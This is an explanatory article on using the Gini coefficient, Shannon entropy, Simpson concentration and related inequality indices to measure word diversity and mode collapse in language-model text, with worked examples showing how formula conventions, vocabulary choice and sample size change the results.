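# Measuring diversity and mode collapse in language model text with the Gini coefficient and other inequality indices

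## Word counts, the Gini coefficient and mode collapse

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the members of a group share a total. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced it in 1912, and economists use it mainly for income and wealth. A value of 0 means that every household has the same income, and a value near 1 means that one household has almost all of it. The same calculation works on a text if each distinct word is treated as a household and the number of times it occurs as that household's income. The value is then high when a few words make up most of the text and low when all its words occur about equally often.

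Some researchers read a high Gini coefficient in a language model's text as a sign of monotony. Some go further and infer mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers or forms although many others would be valid. Whether that inference holds depends on what they count, how the model produced the text, and what has collapsed.

### From a text to a table of counts

Counting words requires a decision about what a word is. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) uses the example of a sentence about a picnic in which *the* occurs three times and every other word once. The sentence has 16 running words (occurrences) but only 14 types (distinct words), so its table of counts has 14 rows, one with a 3 and thirteen with a 1. If the comma and the full stop count as words, the number of running words rises to 18. Whoever counts the words must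 also decide whether *They* and *they* are the same type.

These choices can change the counts considerably in a long text. For Shakespeare, Jurafsky and Martin give roughly 884,000 running words and 31,000 types. *Thermodynamics of words* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) counts 909,658 running words but only 26,866 types in the Project Gutenberg edition of the complete works. Both the editions and the counting rules may differ. The Gini coefficient is calculated from the number of running words and the number of types.

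Some languages do not mark word boundaries. Jurafsky and Martin show that the Chinese sentence for "Yao Ming reaches the finals" has three words under one standard and five under another. It has seven characters, and they note that characters work fairly well as the basic unit for Chinese, though not for Japanese or Thai. A type can therefore be a character instead of a word, but a Gini coefficient computed on characters measures inequality in a different set of counts.

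Language models mostly use model tokens, which are often pieces of words, rather than whole words or characters. The University of Washington lecture slides *Tokenization* describe byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary of these tokens. The algorithm splits a collection of documents into words and starts with single characters as its vocabulary. It then counts all neighbouring pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words tend to end up as single tokens and rare words as several. Frahm and Shepelyansky cite an average of about 4/3 model tokens per English word, so a text of 500 running words has about 670 model tokens.

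A Gini coefficient computed on model tokens is not comparable with one computed on words, because splitting a rare word into common pieces removes a low-count item from the distribution and raises the counts of items that are already more frequent. Older papers add to the confusion by using "token" to mean each occurrence of a word in a text.

### The Lorenz curve and the basic formula

Inequality is usually plotted as a Lorenz curve, which the economist Max Lorenz proposed in 1905. For a text, one sorts the types from rarest to most frequent, then plots the cumulative share of types on the horizontal axis and their cumulative share of all running words on the vertical axis. If all types are equally frequent, any half of the types accounts for half of the running words, and the curve is a straight diagonal called the line of equality. Otherwise the curve falls below the diagonal, because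 the rarer types account for less than their share. Frahm and Shepelyansky compare rare words to poor households and frequent words to rich ones.

The Gini coefficient, G, is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. No drawing is necessary to calculate it. Let V be the number of types, N the number of running words, and f_i the count of the type at position i when the counts run upwards from the smallest. Then:

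G = 2 × sum(i × f_i) / (V × N) − (V + 1)/V

The sum weights each count by its position in the list, so it grows when more of the running words belong to the most frequent types. The last term makes G equal 0 when all counts are the same.

A ten-word text might contain *rain* six times, *wind* twice, and *snow* and *fog* once each. Its word counts in ascending order are 1, 1, 2 and 6, with V = 4 distinct words and N = 10 words in total.

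| Position i | Type | Count f_i | i × f_i | Share of types so far | Share of running words so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fog | 1 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | snow | 1 | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | wind | 2 | 6 | 75% | 40% |
| 4 | rain | 6 | 24 | 100% | 100% |

The products in the fourth column add up to 33. The first term is 2 × 33 / (4 × 10) = 1.65 and the second is 5/4 = 1.25, so G = 1.65 − 1.25 = 0.40. The curve gives the same answer. Its points are in the last two columns. The area under the lines that join them is 0.30, and the area under the diagonal is 0.50. G is twice the difference, or 2 × 0.20 = 0.40.

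G can also be read without a curve, as a measure of how much two types typically differ in frequency relative to the average frequency. Damgaard, in the encyclopedia entry *Gini Coefficient*, recommends this form as the easiest to compute. G is half the average difference between the counts of two randomly chosen types, allowing the same type twice, divided by the average count. In the example, the average difference is 2 and the average count is 2.5, so G is half of 2/2.5, which is again 0.40.

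The same formula gives the picnic sentence a G of about 0.12. This low value reflects the sentence's length more than its style, because almost every word in a single sentence occurs once. The formula also has variants. Frahm and Shepelyansky, for instance, subtract 1 from every count before drawing the curve, which changes the value.

G depends only on the word counts. It stays at 0.40 if *sorrow* replaces *rain* throughout, or if the ten words are shuffled into any other order.

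### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one model token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the next word after "So long and thanks for" is *all* with probability 0.44, *the* with 0.33, *your* with 0.15 and *that* with 0.08. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a different text each time.

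Users can make the draw more or less adventurous with a setting called temperature, T. The model first computes a raw score s(w) for each token w, and the formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, another set of slides, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / sum of exp(s(w′)/T) over all tokens w′

If the four probabilities above hold at T = 1 and there are no other candidates, then at T = 0.5 *all* rises from 0.44 to about 0.58 and *that* falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. At T = 2 they are about 0.35 and 0.15. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, describe a trade-off in which sharply peaked probabilities lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. Two other common settings remove unlikely candidates before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the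 most likely tokens up to a total probability p. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Word counts from generated text therefore depend on these settings as well as on the model.

The model's probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text. It has had no special training to answer questions or obey instructions, so it may follow a question with more questions. Because pretraining aims to match existing writing, a good base model at T = 1 should use words about as unevenly as its training text does. This makes it a natural point of comparison for models that have been trained further.

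Alignment training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first continue training the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. They then usually adjust it towards responses that people prefer, either directly from pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Jurafsky and Martin reserve "alignment" for this later stage, but many writers use it for both. Many researchers suspect that alignment training narrows what a model produces, although the literature review in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) includes findings on both sides.

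### What "mode collapse" refers to

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generators called generative adversarial networks. One network, the generator, turns random inputs into pictures, while another, the discriminator, learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as the generator learning to map several different random inputs to the same output. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. A partly collapsed generator can produce many pictures with the same colour scheme, or many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

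A "mode" here is a peak in a probability distribution. The distribution of real animal photographs has many peaks (dogs, cats, horses), and a collapsed generator covers only some of them. The thesis *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) includes a proof of why training can push a generator toward collapse. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by turning every input into the one picture that the discriminator scores as most likely to be real.

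Most language models do not train against a discriminator, so the term "mode collapse" is applied to them without its original mechanism. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization*, calls the usage for language models "somewhat loose" and lists the phenomena it covers, from missing modes in the original sense to degeneration (text that becomes repetitive) and catastrophic forgetting (a network's loss of old abilities as it learns new ones). The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* uses the term for the loss of variety after alignment training, with examples such as models that keep turning unrhymed poetry back into rhyme. Because this definition includes a cause, accepting it partly assumes that alignment training is responsible before anything has been measured.

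Researchers also disagree about the standard for judging mode collapse. Rios-Sialer treats it as a failure to capture the diversity of the training data, so a model that faithfully copied monotonous training texts would not have collapsed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, instead use prompts that allow many reasonable answers and examine how few of them models give. The second standard is more useful to someone who wants varied text, but it requires judging which answers are reasonable.

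At least three different things go by the name, and they can occur separately.

A model can get stuck repeating a phrase within one output. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which evaluates methods for putting a model's internal states into words, tests for this with every run of four consecutive tokens in the output, including overlapping runs. The test calculates the fraction 1 − U/M, where M is the number of runs and U is the number of different ones, and flags an output that has at least eight runs and a fraction of 0.5 or more. For example, if an output is a four-token phrase that appears five times in a row, it has 17 runs, of which 4 are different, so the fraction is about 0.76 and the test flags it.

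Mode collapse can mean that a model gives similar outputs to the same prompt. Each text may be varied on its own, so the similarity only shows when someone repeats the prompt and compares the answers. Jiang and colleagues call this intra-model repetition. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* also measures similarity between outputs, but it looks for identical outputs to *different* inputs, which is closer to the term's original meaning for image generators.

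Different models can give similar answers, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around time as a weaver. Two models also gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the match is weak evidence about models from different developers.

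Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the time metaphors and found that several methods of analysis contradict the finding of two clusters. They also argue that much of the measured similarity arises because the texts answer the same prompt. Some similarity remains after they allow for this, and they leave open whether the larger effect is real. It is therefore hard to tell how much similarity is too much, even with methods made for comparing whole answers.

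Word counts are a quick substitute for such comparisons. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that unmodified models' ten most frequent words make up 25.5% of their generated tokens, and interprets this as mode collapse. The figure is a concentration share, not a Gini coefficient, but the reasoning is the same. It is fairly convincing there because the task, the Divergent Association Task, asks for a list of words as unrelated to one another as possible. Each word is an answer, so a model that keeps listing *galaxy* and *xylophone* is repeating its answers. In ordinary prose, the most frequent words are ones like *the* and *of*, which every writer needs to form grammatical sentences, so a heavy concentration on them need not mean that the model is repeating answers.

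It is hard to tell from uneven word counts whether an output repeats itself, a model's outputs resemble each other, or different models write alike, partly because the counts leave out information. A table of counts omits the order of the words, and pooling many outputs into one table also omits which output each word came from. But word counts can reveal patterns that comparisons of whole texts miss. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of 1.1 million poems from 16 models, found that the models overuse a small set of stock words such as "light" while still having a long tail of other vocabulary, and that measures of self-similarity can hide the vocabulary peculiar to each model. In a corpus of that size, the stock words and the long tail of rare words both pull the Lorenz curve down, so either could produce a high G.

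## How the choice of formula, vocabulary and sample size changes the result

Different versions of the Gini formula can rank the same two texts in a different order. Text A, the weather example, has ten words, with counts of 1, 1, 2 and 6. Text B also has ten words but only two types, each occurring five times. The basic formula gives G = 0.40 for A and G = 0 for B. Anyone who reads a high G as a sign of monotony would have to call B more varied, although it has half as many types.

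The formula measures evenness, which is how equally a text uses the types that occur in it. B uses both of its types equally, so its G is 0. Having more types does not in itself lower a text's G, and a new word can even make it score as less diverse. If B gains a third type that occurs once, its counts become 1, 5 and 5, and G rises from 0 to 0.24.

### Observed types or a fixed vocabulary

The basic formula gives the observed-type Gini, which leaves out every word that the text does not contain. The alternative is to choose a reference list of types in advance and count any that do not occur as zero, much as a measure of income inequality can include households that earn nothing.

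Suppose the reference list has ten types and contains all the words of both texts. The counts for A are then six zeros followed by 1, 1, 2 and 6, and those for B are eight zeros followed by 5 and 5. The same formula now gives G = 0.76 for A and 0.80 for B, so A looks more diverse.

One version can be converted into the other without counting again. The zeros add a flat stretch at the start of the Lorenz curve and squeeze the rest of the curve into the remaining width. If 4 of 10 types occur, the old curve has to fit into 40% of the width, and the area under it shrinks to 40% as well. That area is always (1 − G)/2, so:

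fixed-vocabulary G = 1 − (V_observed / V_reference) × (1 − observed-type G)

For A this is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, and for B it is 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.80.

The length of the list does not affect which text has the lower G, as long as the list contains every type in both texts. The ranking depends only on V_observed × (1 − observed-type G), which is 2.4 for A and 2 for B. But a longer list makes the difference in G smaller. On a list of 10,000 types, G is 0.99976 for A and 0.99980 for B, and both round to 1.000.

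A long word list also limits how low G can be. A text of 500 running words can contain at most 500 types, so on a list of 10,000 its G is at least 0.95 even if no word occurs twice. Researchers who study recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products) face the same problem. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a Gini coefficient that is 0 only if all items in the dataset get equal exposure, so items that the system never recommends count as zeros. If there are fewer recommendation slots than items, some items get no exposure and the coefficient cannot reach 0. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) corrects for this in a version that gives more weight to the top of each user's list, by subtracting the lowest attainable value and dividing by the attainable range. The same correction would work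 for words, and the 500-word text without repetition would then score 0 instead of 0.95.

Choosing the list is easy for model tokens, because every language model has a fixed vocabulary of them, but it is harder for words. A dictionary leaves out names and misspellings, and dropping those from the text also changes the number of running words. A list of all the types in the texts under comparison avoids this, but the values then change whenever someone adds another text.

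Some tools narrow the vocabulary instead. *ZipfExplorer*, by Coats, describes an online tool that compares two texts and calculates G only over the types they share. Users can also remove up to 200 of the most frequent English words, which Coats notes often lowers G. In text A, removing *rain* leaves counts of 1, 1 and 2 and reduces G from 0.40 to 0.17. G values calculated with and without function words such as *the* and *of* are therefore not comparable. Coats also labels the scale from 0 for no diversity to 1 for maximum diversity, which is backwards because the formula in the same paper gives 0 when all types are equally frequent.

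### Subtracting one from every count

The third convention, which Frahm and Shepelyansky use, subtracts one from each word's count, so a word that occurs once has a value of 0. Text A's values become 0, 0, 1 and 5, and its G rises from 0.40 to 0.67. Text B's values become 4 and 4, and its G stays at 0.

The rise follows from reading G as half the average difference between two types, divided by the average count. Subtracting 1 from every count leaves all the differences as they were but lowers the average, in this case from 2.5 to 1.5. With m for the mean count, N/V, the conversion is:

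G on counts = G on reduced counts × (m − 1)/m

For A, this gives 0.67 × 1.5/2.5 = 0.40.

The convention matters most in short texts, where m is close to 1. The picnic sentence has a G of 0.12 on plain counts and 0.93 on reduced counts, because *the* is the only word with a count above zero after the subtraction. If no word in a text repeats, all the reduced counts are zero and G is undefined.

The difference is smaller in books. The mean count in Frahm and Shepelyansky's 16 data sets ranges from about 5 to about 62, so their values are converted to plain counts by multiplying by a factor between 0.81 and 0.98. This can still change the order of two books whose values are close. Anyone comparing a published G with a newly calculated one needs to know which convention the publication used.

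### What Zipf's law implies for G

Word counts in ordinary language are very uneven, but they follow a fairly regular pattern. According to Zipf's law, the second most frequent word occurs about half as often as the most frequent one, the third about a third as often, and so on. A word's count is therefore about C/r, where C is a constant and r is the word's rank, starting with 1 for the most frequent word.

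We can calculate G for a text that follows this law exactly. *Concentration indices for measuring and comparing of word frequency lists* (Martynenko, 2017) covers the Gini index for rank distributions of this kind, and the simplest case takes only a few lines to derive.

The total number of running words is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/V). The sum in brackets is the harmonic number, H_V, so N = C × H_V. The basic formula needs the positions to run upwards from the rarest type, so the word at rank r has position V + 1 − r. Multiplying each position by its count and adding up the products gives:

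sum of (V + 1 − r) × C/r = C × ((V + 1) × H_V − V)

Putting this into the formula for G cancels C and leaves:

G = (V + 1)/V − 2/H_V

G therefore depends only on the number of types. The table shows G for three vocabulary sizes under all three conventions, assuming the rarest type occurs once.

| Types | Running words | Observed-type G | G on reduced counts | Fixed-vocabulary G, list of 100,000 types |
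|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 7,500 | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | about 97,900 | 0.796 | 0.886 | 0.980 |
| 100,000 | about 1.21 million | 0.835 | 0.910 | 0.835 |

Under the same law, a larger vocabulary raises the observed-type G. This makes G awkward as a measure of monotony, because a writer who knows more words and distributes them by the same rule gets a higher value. A larger vocabulary lowers the fixed-vocabulary G, however, because it covers more of the reference list.

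G increases slowly with V because the harmonic number grows roughly as the logarithm of V. A text that followed Zipf's law exactly would need about 270 million types to reach a G of 0.90 over its observed types.

Real counts are whole numbers, but those from an exact Zipf law generally are not. Rounding the counts for 1,000 types down to whole numbers raises G from 0.734 to 0.768, and exactly half of the types then occur once. That share is realistic, since Coats reports that 47% of the types in *A Tale of Two Cities* occur once.

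Real texts also differ in how steeply the counts fall. Araújo, Cristófaro-Silva and Yehia (2026), in *Entropy of a Zipfian Distributed Lexicon*, use the general form of the law, in which the count is proportional to 1/r^s. They put the exponent s at about 1 for natural languages, but cite 1.42 for military combat text and 1.66 for child speech. The derivation works in the same way with s in place:

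G = (V + 1)/V − (2/V) × (sum of 1/r^(s−1)) / (sum of 1/r^s)

With 1,000 types and s = 1.2, G is 0.856, which is higher than with 100,000 types and s = 1. A modest increase in steepness can therefore raise G more than a hundredfold increase in vocabulary. Readers cannot tell from a single G whether steepness or vocabulary has changed.

### Why longer samples shift the result

A longer text usually has more types, so its G tends to be higher even if the writing stays the same. As the text goes on, the counts of *the* and *of* keep growing while new words appear with a count of 1, so the gap between the highest and lowest counts widens. Coats likewise expects the shorter of two texts to have the lower G.

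The American National Corpus, the largest of Frahm and Shepelyansky's 16 data sets, has about 18 million running words and 294,000 types. It also has the highest G, which they suggest may come from mixing text by many authors. But a vocabulary of that size would raise G by itself, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Some immunologists, by contrast, treat the Gini coefficient as comparable across samples of different sizes. They calculate it on clones, which are groups of immune cells descended from the same ancestor. A clone corresponds to a type and its size to a count. *Pandemic, Epidemic, Endemic* compares samples of 836 to 105,323 sequences and argues that the comparison is fair because G uses percentages rather than absolute numbers.

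The Gini coefficient G can change with sample size because a larger sample contains types that a smaller one missed, and these enter at the bottom of the list of counts. Duplicating the same text does not change G, since it only doubles every count (counts of 1, 1, 2 and 6 give 0.40, and so do 2, 2, 4 and 12).

G can vary with text length even when the shape of the word frequency distribution does not. *A scaling law beyond Zipf's law and its relation to Heaps' law* (2013) found that this distribution keeps the same shape at every text length, and that length only sets its scale and the size of the vocabulary. But a short text shows only part of that shape, because no word in it can occur less than once. A longer text includes more of the rare words, and these enter the calculation of G.

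Dividing by text length or taking logarithms does not stop a vocabulary measure from depending on length. The best-known measure, the type-token ratio, is V/N, the number of distinct words (types) divided by the number of running words. It falls as a text grows, because common words keep recurring. The documentation of zipfR, a software package for word frequencies, lists several of the many corrections. One is Herdan's C, log V / log N, which assumes that vocabulary grows as a fixed power of text length. Zechner (2023), in *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness*, tested a number of existing measures on several Swedish corpora and found that they depend on length. He also found that the pattern of change with length differs by genre, so a correction fitted to newspapers may not suit novels.

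### Drawing samples of equal size

The more reliable remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. One picks a sample size no larger than the shortest text, draws that many running words at random without replacement from each text, and calculates G for each sample. Because G varies from draw to draw, one repeats this many times and averages the results for each text.

Drawing fewer words from the same source can lower G. Text A has ten words, and there are 252 ways to choose five of them. Across all 252 samples, the average G is 0.22 and the highest is 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the whole text.

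In text B, by contrast, the average G over the 252 possible samples rises from 0 to 0.14, because five words cannot divide equally between two types and chance alone makes the counts uneven. This effect is weak in ordinary prose, where the counts are already far from equal, but it means that a small sample does not always lower G. Small samples also reduce the differences between texts. The gap in G between A and B is 0.40 on ten words and only 0.08 on five.

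Samples are therefore best kept as large as possible, and immunologists have studied how small they can be. *Clinical T Cell Receptor Repertoire Deep Sequencing and Analysis* notes that researchers typically cut all samples to the size of the smallest, or to an arbitrary percentage of the largest. Because such samples might not be representative, the study cut each one down in steps of 1%, drew 30 random subsamples at each step, and used the rate at which G declined to find the smallest acceptable size. *A comprehensive evaluation of diversity measures for TCR repertoire profiling* drew 100 subsamples at each size and measured how much each index varied between draws and how far it was from its value for the full data. Both measurements would be useful for text, since an index can be stable across draws and still be consistently too low.

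Random draws have a weakness specific to language, because writers do not choose words at random. The draws rest on what Dębowski (2023), in *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models*, calls the standard urn model, in which a shorter text looks like a random sample of words from a longer one. A passage about a shipwreck in a novel repeats *ship* and *water*, while 500 words drawn at random from across the whole novel probably repeat such words less. Comparing those 500 words with one 500-word answer from a language model would favour the novel.

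Using continuous passages of equal length avoids this. The moving-average type-token ratio does so by calculating the ratio for every stretch of, say, 25 words and averaging the results. LexicalRichness, a Python package for vocabulary measures, includes an example text of 57 words and 39 types, which has an ordinary type-token ratio of 0.68 and a moving average over 25 words of 0.84. The same procedure could be used with G, but most counts in a 25-word window are 1, so there is little inequality to measure. Windows of several hundred words would work better.

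### Entropy, Simpson concentration and related indices

Many studies of generated text report other indices from the same family as G. All of them are calculated from the share p of each type, which is its count divided by N. The shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for A, and 0.5 and 0.5 for B.

Shannon entropy, H, is the average surprise of a word drawn at random from the text, where a rare word is more surprising than a common one:

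H = −sum of p × ln p

H is 1.09 for A and 0.69 for B. It rises when there are more types and when their counts become more equal. Some authors, including Coats, use logarithms to base 2, which gives 1.57 and 1 for the same texts. Types with a count of zero add nothing to the sum, but a program that takes the logarithm of zero will fail. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* avoids this by summing over only the items that occur.

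The Theil index is ln V − H, the difference between the maximum entropy for V types and the actual entropy. Over the observed types, it is 0.30 for A and 0 for B. Like the observed-type Gini, it measures unevenness and ignores the number of types, and the ranking of A and B also reverses with a fixed vocabulary. With ten reference types, ln 10 replaces ln V, and the index is 1.21 for A and 1.61 for B.

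Simpson concentration is the probability that two running words drawn at random belong to the same type, so a lower value means more diversity. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) uses the version with replacement, in which the same occurrence can be drawn twice. This version is the sum of p², which is 0.42 for A and 0.50 for B. The version without replacement divides the sum of f × (f − 1) by N × (N − 1), where f is a type's count, and gives 0.36 and 0.44. LexicalRichness's output of 0.0157 for its 57-word example fits the version without replacement. With replacement, the same text would score 0.033, more than twice as much. For long texts the two versions are nearly the same.

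Yule's K, which the statistician George Udny Yule introduced for literary vocabulary, is almost the same quantity on a larger scale: 10,000 × sum of f × (f − 1) / N². It is 3,200 for A and 4,000 for B. These values are very high because the texts are very short and repetitive. The LexicalRichness example has a K of 154.

The Gini-Simpson index is 1 minus the sum of p², or 0.58 for A and 0.50 for B. It is the probability that two random running words belong to *different* types, so it rises with diversity, whereas the Gini coefficient rises with inequality. Machine-learning software often calls the Gini-Simpson index "Gini impurity". If a paper reports "Gini" without a formula, the term could refer to either measure, so a high value could mean either high diversity or high inequality.

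Values such as 1.09 or 0.42 are easier to picture when converted to an effective number of types, which is the number of equally frequent types that would give the same value. For entropy, this number is exp(H), which is 2.97 for A. For Simpson concentration, it is 1 divided by the sum of p², which is 2.38 for A. B has two equally frequent types, so both of its effective numbers are 2.

| Index | Text A (1, 1, 2, 6) | Text B (5, 5) | More diverse text |
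|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-type G | 0.40 | 0 | B |
| G on reduced counts | 0.67 | 0 | B |
| Theil index | 0.30 | 0 | B |
| Fixed-vocabulary G, ten types | 0.76 | 0.80 | A |
| Type-token ratio | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| Shannon entropy | 1.09 | 0.69 | A |
| Simpson concentration, with replacement | 0.42 | 0.50 | A |
| Yule's K | 3,200 | 4,000 | A |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.58 | 0.50 | A |
| Effective number of types, from entropy | 2.97 | 2 | A |
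| Effective number of types, from Simpson | 2.38 | 2 | A |

B scores as more diverse on the indices that measure only evenness. On the others, having more types also raises measured diversity. If one study finds higher entropy in human text and another finds a higher observed-type Gini in it, their results may therefore be fully consistent.

### Which words each index responds to

Effective numbers belong to the family of Hill numbers, whose order parameter controls how much rare types matter. At order 0 every type counts equally, however rare, so the result is V. *Computational Evaluation of B-Cell Clone Sizes in Bulk Populations* calls this richness and notes that two samples can have the same richness but very different clone sizes. Order 1 gives the entropy version, and order 2 gives the Simpson version, which squares the shares and so gives rare types almost no weight.

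If word frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly and the vocabulary grows from 1,000 to 10,000 types, the effective number of types at order 0 grows tenfold. The effective number based on entropy grows about fourfold, from 180 to 740, and the one based on Simpson concentration grows only from 34 to 58. The Simpson number grows least because it depends on the chance of drawing the same word twice, and most of the added words are too rare to add much to that chance.

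The same property determines how much a small sample distorts each index, since small samples miss rare types. *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* cut samples of immune-cell sequences to as little as 1% and found that the Hill numbers changed considerably at orders below 1. Araújo and colleagues warn that truncating a sample can badly distort entropy, even though entropy gives rare words less weight than a plain count of types does. Simpson concentration without replacement is the safest of these indices. Its average over all five-word samples of text A is exactly its value for the full text, 0.36. The version with replacement averages 0.48 over the same samples, compared with 0.42 for the full text. In long texts, both versions and Yule's K barely change under random sampling.

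G does not fit neatly into this order, because it weights shares by their position in the list instead of raising them to a power. Replacing one occurrence of a word with another word changes G in proportion to the number of positions between the two. Moving 1% of all running words across half of the list changes G by 0.01. In a vocabulary of thousands, moving the same share between two of the hundred most frequent words changes G very little, because those words are close together in the list.

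The Gini coefficient can barely change when a model overuses a favourite word. Suppose a text follows Zipf's law with 10,000 types, so that its most frequent word makes up about 10% of the running words. If that word's share rises by 5 percentage points at the expense of the words ranked 11 to 100, a reader would probably notice. Simpson concentration rises from 0.017 to 0.030, and the effective number of types based on it falls from 58 to 34. The effective number based on entropy falls from 740 to about 610. The Gini coefficient rises only from 0.7958 to 0.7962.

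## Constructed cases in which word inequality and mode collapse come apart

A model can collapse completely without changing the Gini coefficient of its word counts. Suppose it answers every request for a poem with the same 100-word poem, which has 70 types. Sixty of them occur once, five occur twice, three occur four times, one occurs six times and one occurs twelve times. G for this poem is 0.28. After 1,000 requests, every count in the pooled corpus is 1,000 times as large, but G is still 0.28.

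Duplicating a text multiplies every word count by the same number, which leaves G unchanged. Economists want this property because a country's inequality should not depend on whether they record incomes in euros or cents. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (Komarova, 2026) considers only indices that have it.

The table compares the repeated poem with a varied corpus of about the same length that follows Zipf's law with 10,000 types.

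| | One copy | 1,000 copies | Varied corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running words | 100 | 100,000 | about 97,900 |
| Types | 70 | 70 | 10,000 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.70 | 0.0007 | 0.10 |
| Observed-type G | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| G on reduced counts | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Fixed-vocabulary G, list of 10,000 types | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Shannon entropy | 3.96 | 3.96 | 6.61 |
| Simpson concentration, with replacement | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

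Entropy and Simpson concentration do not change with repetition either. The type-token ratio falls, but it also falls as varied text gets longer. G on reduced counts drops from 0.92 to 0.28, so under that convention the repetition looks like a large gain in diversity.

The observed-type G is also much lower for the collapsed corpus than for the varied one, so anyone who reads a high G as a sign of monotony would mistake the varied corpus for the collapsed one. Entropy, Simpson concentration and the fixed-vocabulary G rank the two correctly, but only because a short poem has few types. If the model printed a novel over and over, these indices would have the same values as for a varied corpus with the novel's word frequencies.

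Something close to this happens in practice. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives five endings that a model wrote at a temperature of 0.25 for a story about a fire next door. Four are "It was a fire." and the fifth is a longer sentence about a minor fire. G for the five endings together is 0.38. If the fifth had also been "It was a fire.", each of the four words would have occurred five times and G would have been 0.

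### Different outputs with the same pooled counts

Pooling a model's answers before counting words can also hide repeated answers. Suppose model X answers a prompt twice, both times with "a b", where the letters stand for words. Model Y answers the same prompt with "a a" and then with "b b". Only X repeated its answer, but both pooled corpora contain *a* twice and *b* twice, so G is 0 and entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, for both models.

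No other index computed on the pooled counts could distinguish X from Y, because the two tables are identical. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a measurement failure "structural" if nothing computed from the available data would reveal it, and "incidental" if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has used it. The failure here is structural for someone who kept only the pooled table, but incidental for someone who still has the separate outputs.

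With the separate outputs, entropy can be divided into two parts. Let w_j be the share of all running words that come from output j. Then:

entropy of the pooled corpus = sum of w_j × entropy of output j + Jensen-Shannon divergence

The first part is the average entropy within outputs. The second part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the outputs' word distributions differ. For X, the parts are 0.69 and 0, because each answer uses both words equally and the answers are identical. For Y, they are 0 and 0.69, because each answer uses only one word and the answers have no words in common.

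*Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* also describes the divergence as the information gained by keeping two distributions separate instead of pooling them. Someone who draws the word *a* from Y's corpus can tell which answer it came from, but drawing it from X's corpus gives no information about its source.

*LDA2Net* (2021) gives the formula for any number of distributions. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) notes that researchers often use equal weights or weights proportional to length, but when outputs differ in length, only the proportional weights reproduce the entropy of the pooled corpus. For 1,000 copies of the poem, the divergence is 0 and all 3.96 units of entropy come from within the copies. For 1,000 equally long poems with no words in common, the divergence would be ln 1,000, or about 6.91.

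These values assume that only the counts in each output matter. If the outputs are samples of how a model writes, chance differences between them raise the divergence. Suppose a model writes two-word answers, choosing *a* or *b* with equal probability for each word. Every answer comes from the same distribution, but the average divergence between two answers is about 0.19. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives this bias for texts that follow Zipf's law. Altmann, Dias and Gerlach (2016), in *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts*, also found that words in a particular frequency range dominate such divergences, and estimated how much text is needed for a reliable value.

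### Why the Gini coefficient has no equally clean split

The closest equivalent for G treats each output as a source of income. A word's total count is the sum of its counts in each output, just as a household's income may be the sum of its wages and rent. According to Urban (2022), the two most widely used methods of this kind are those of Rao (1969) and Lerman and Yitzhaki (1985). In the Lerman-Yitzhaki method, a source's contribution to G is the product of its share of all income, its own G, and a correlation between income from that source and the ranking of total income.

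This method gives the same result for X and Y. The words *a* and *b* have equal totals and therefore the same rank. An output's counts then have no ranking to correlate with, so every contribution is 0. Urban defends Rao's method against the objections that it assigns zero to an evenly distributed source and that its contributions have no meaningful interpretation. Both objections apply here because X's answers are evenly distributed.

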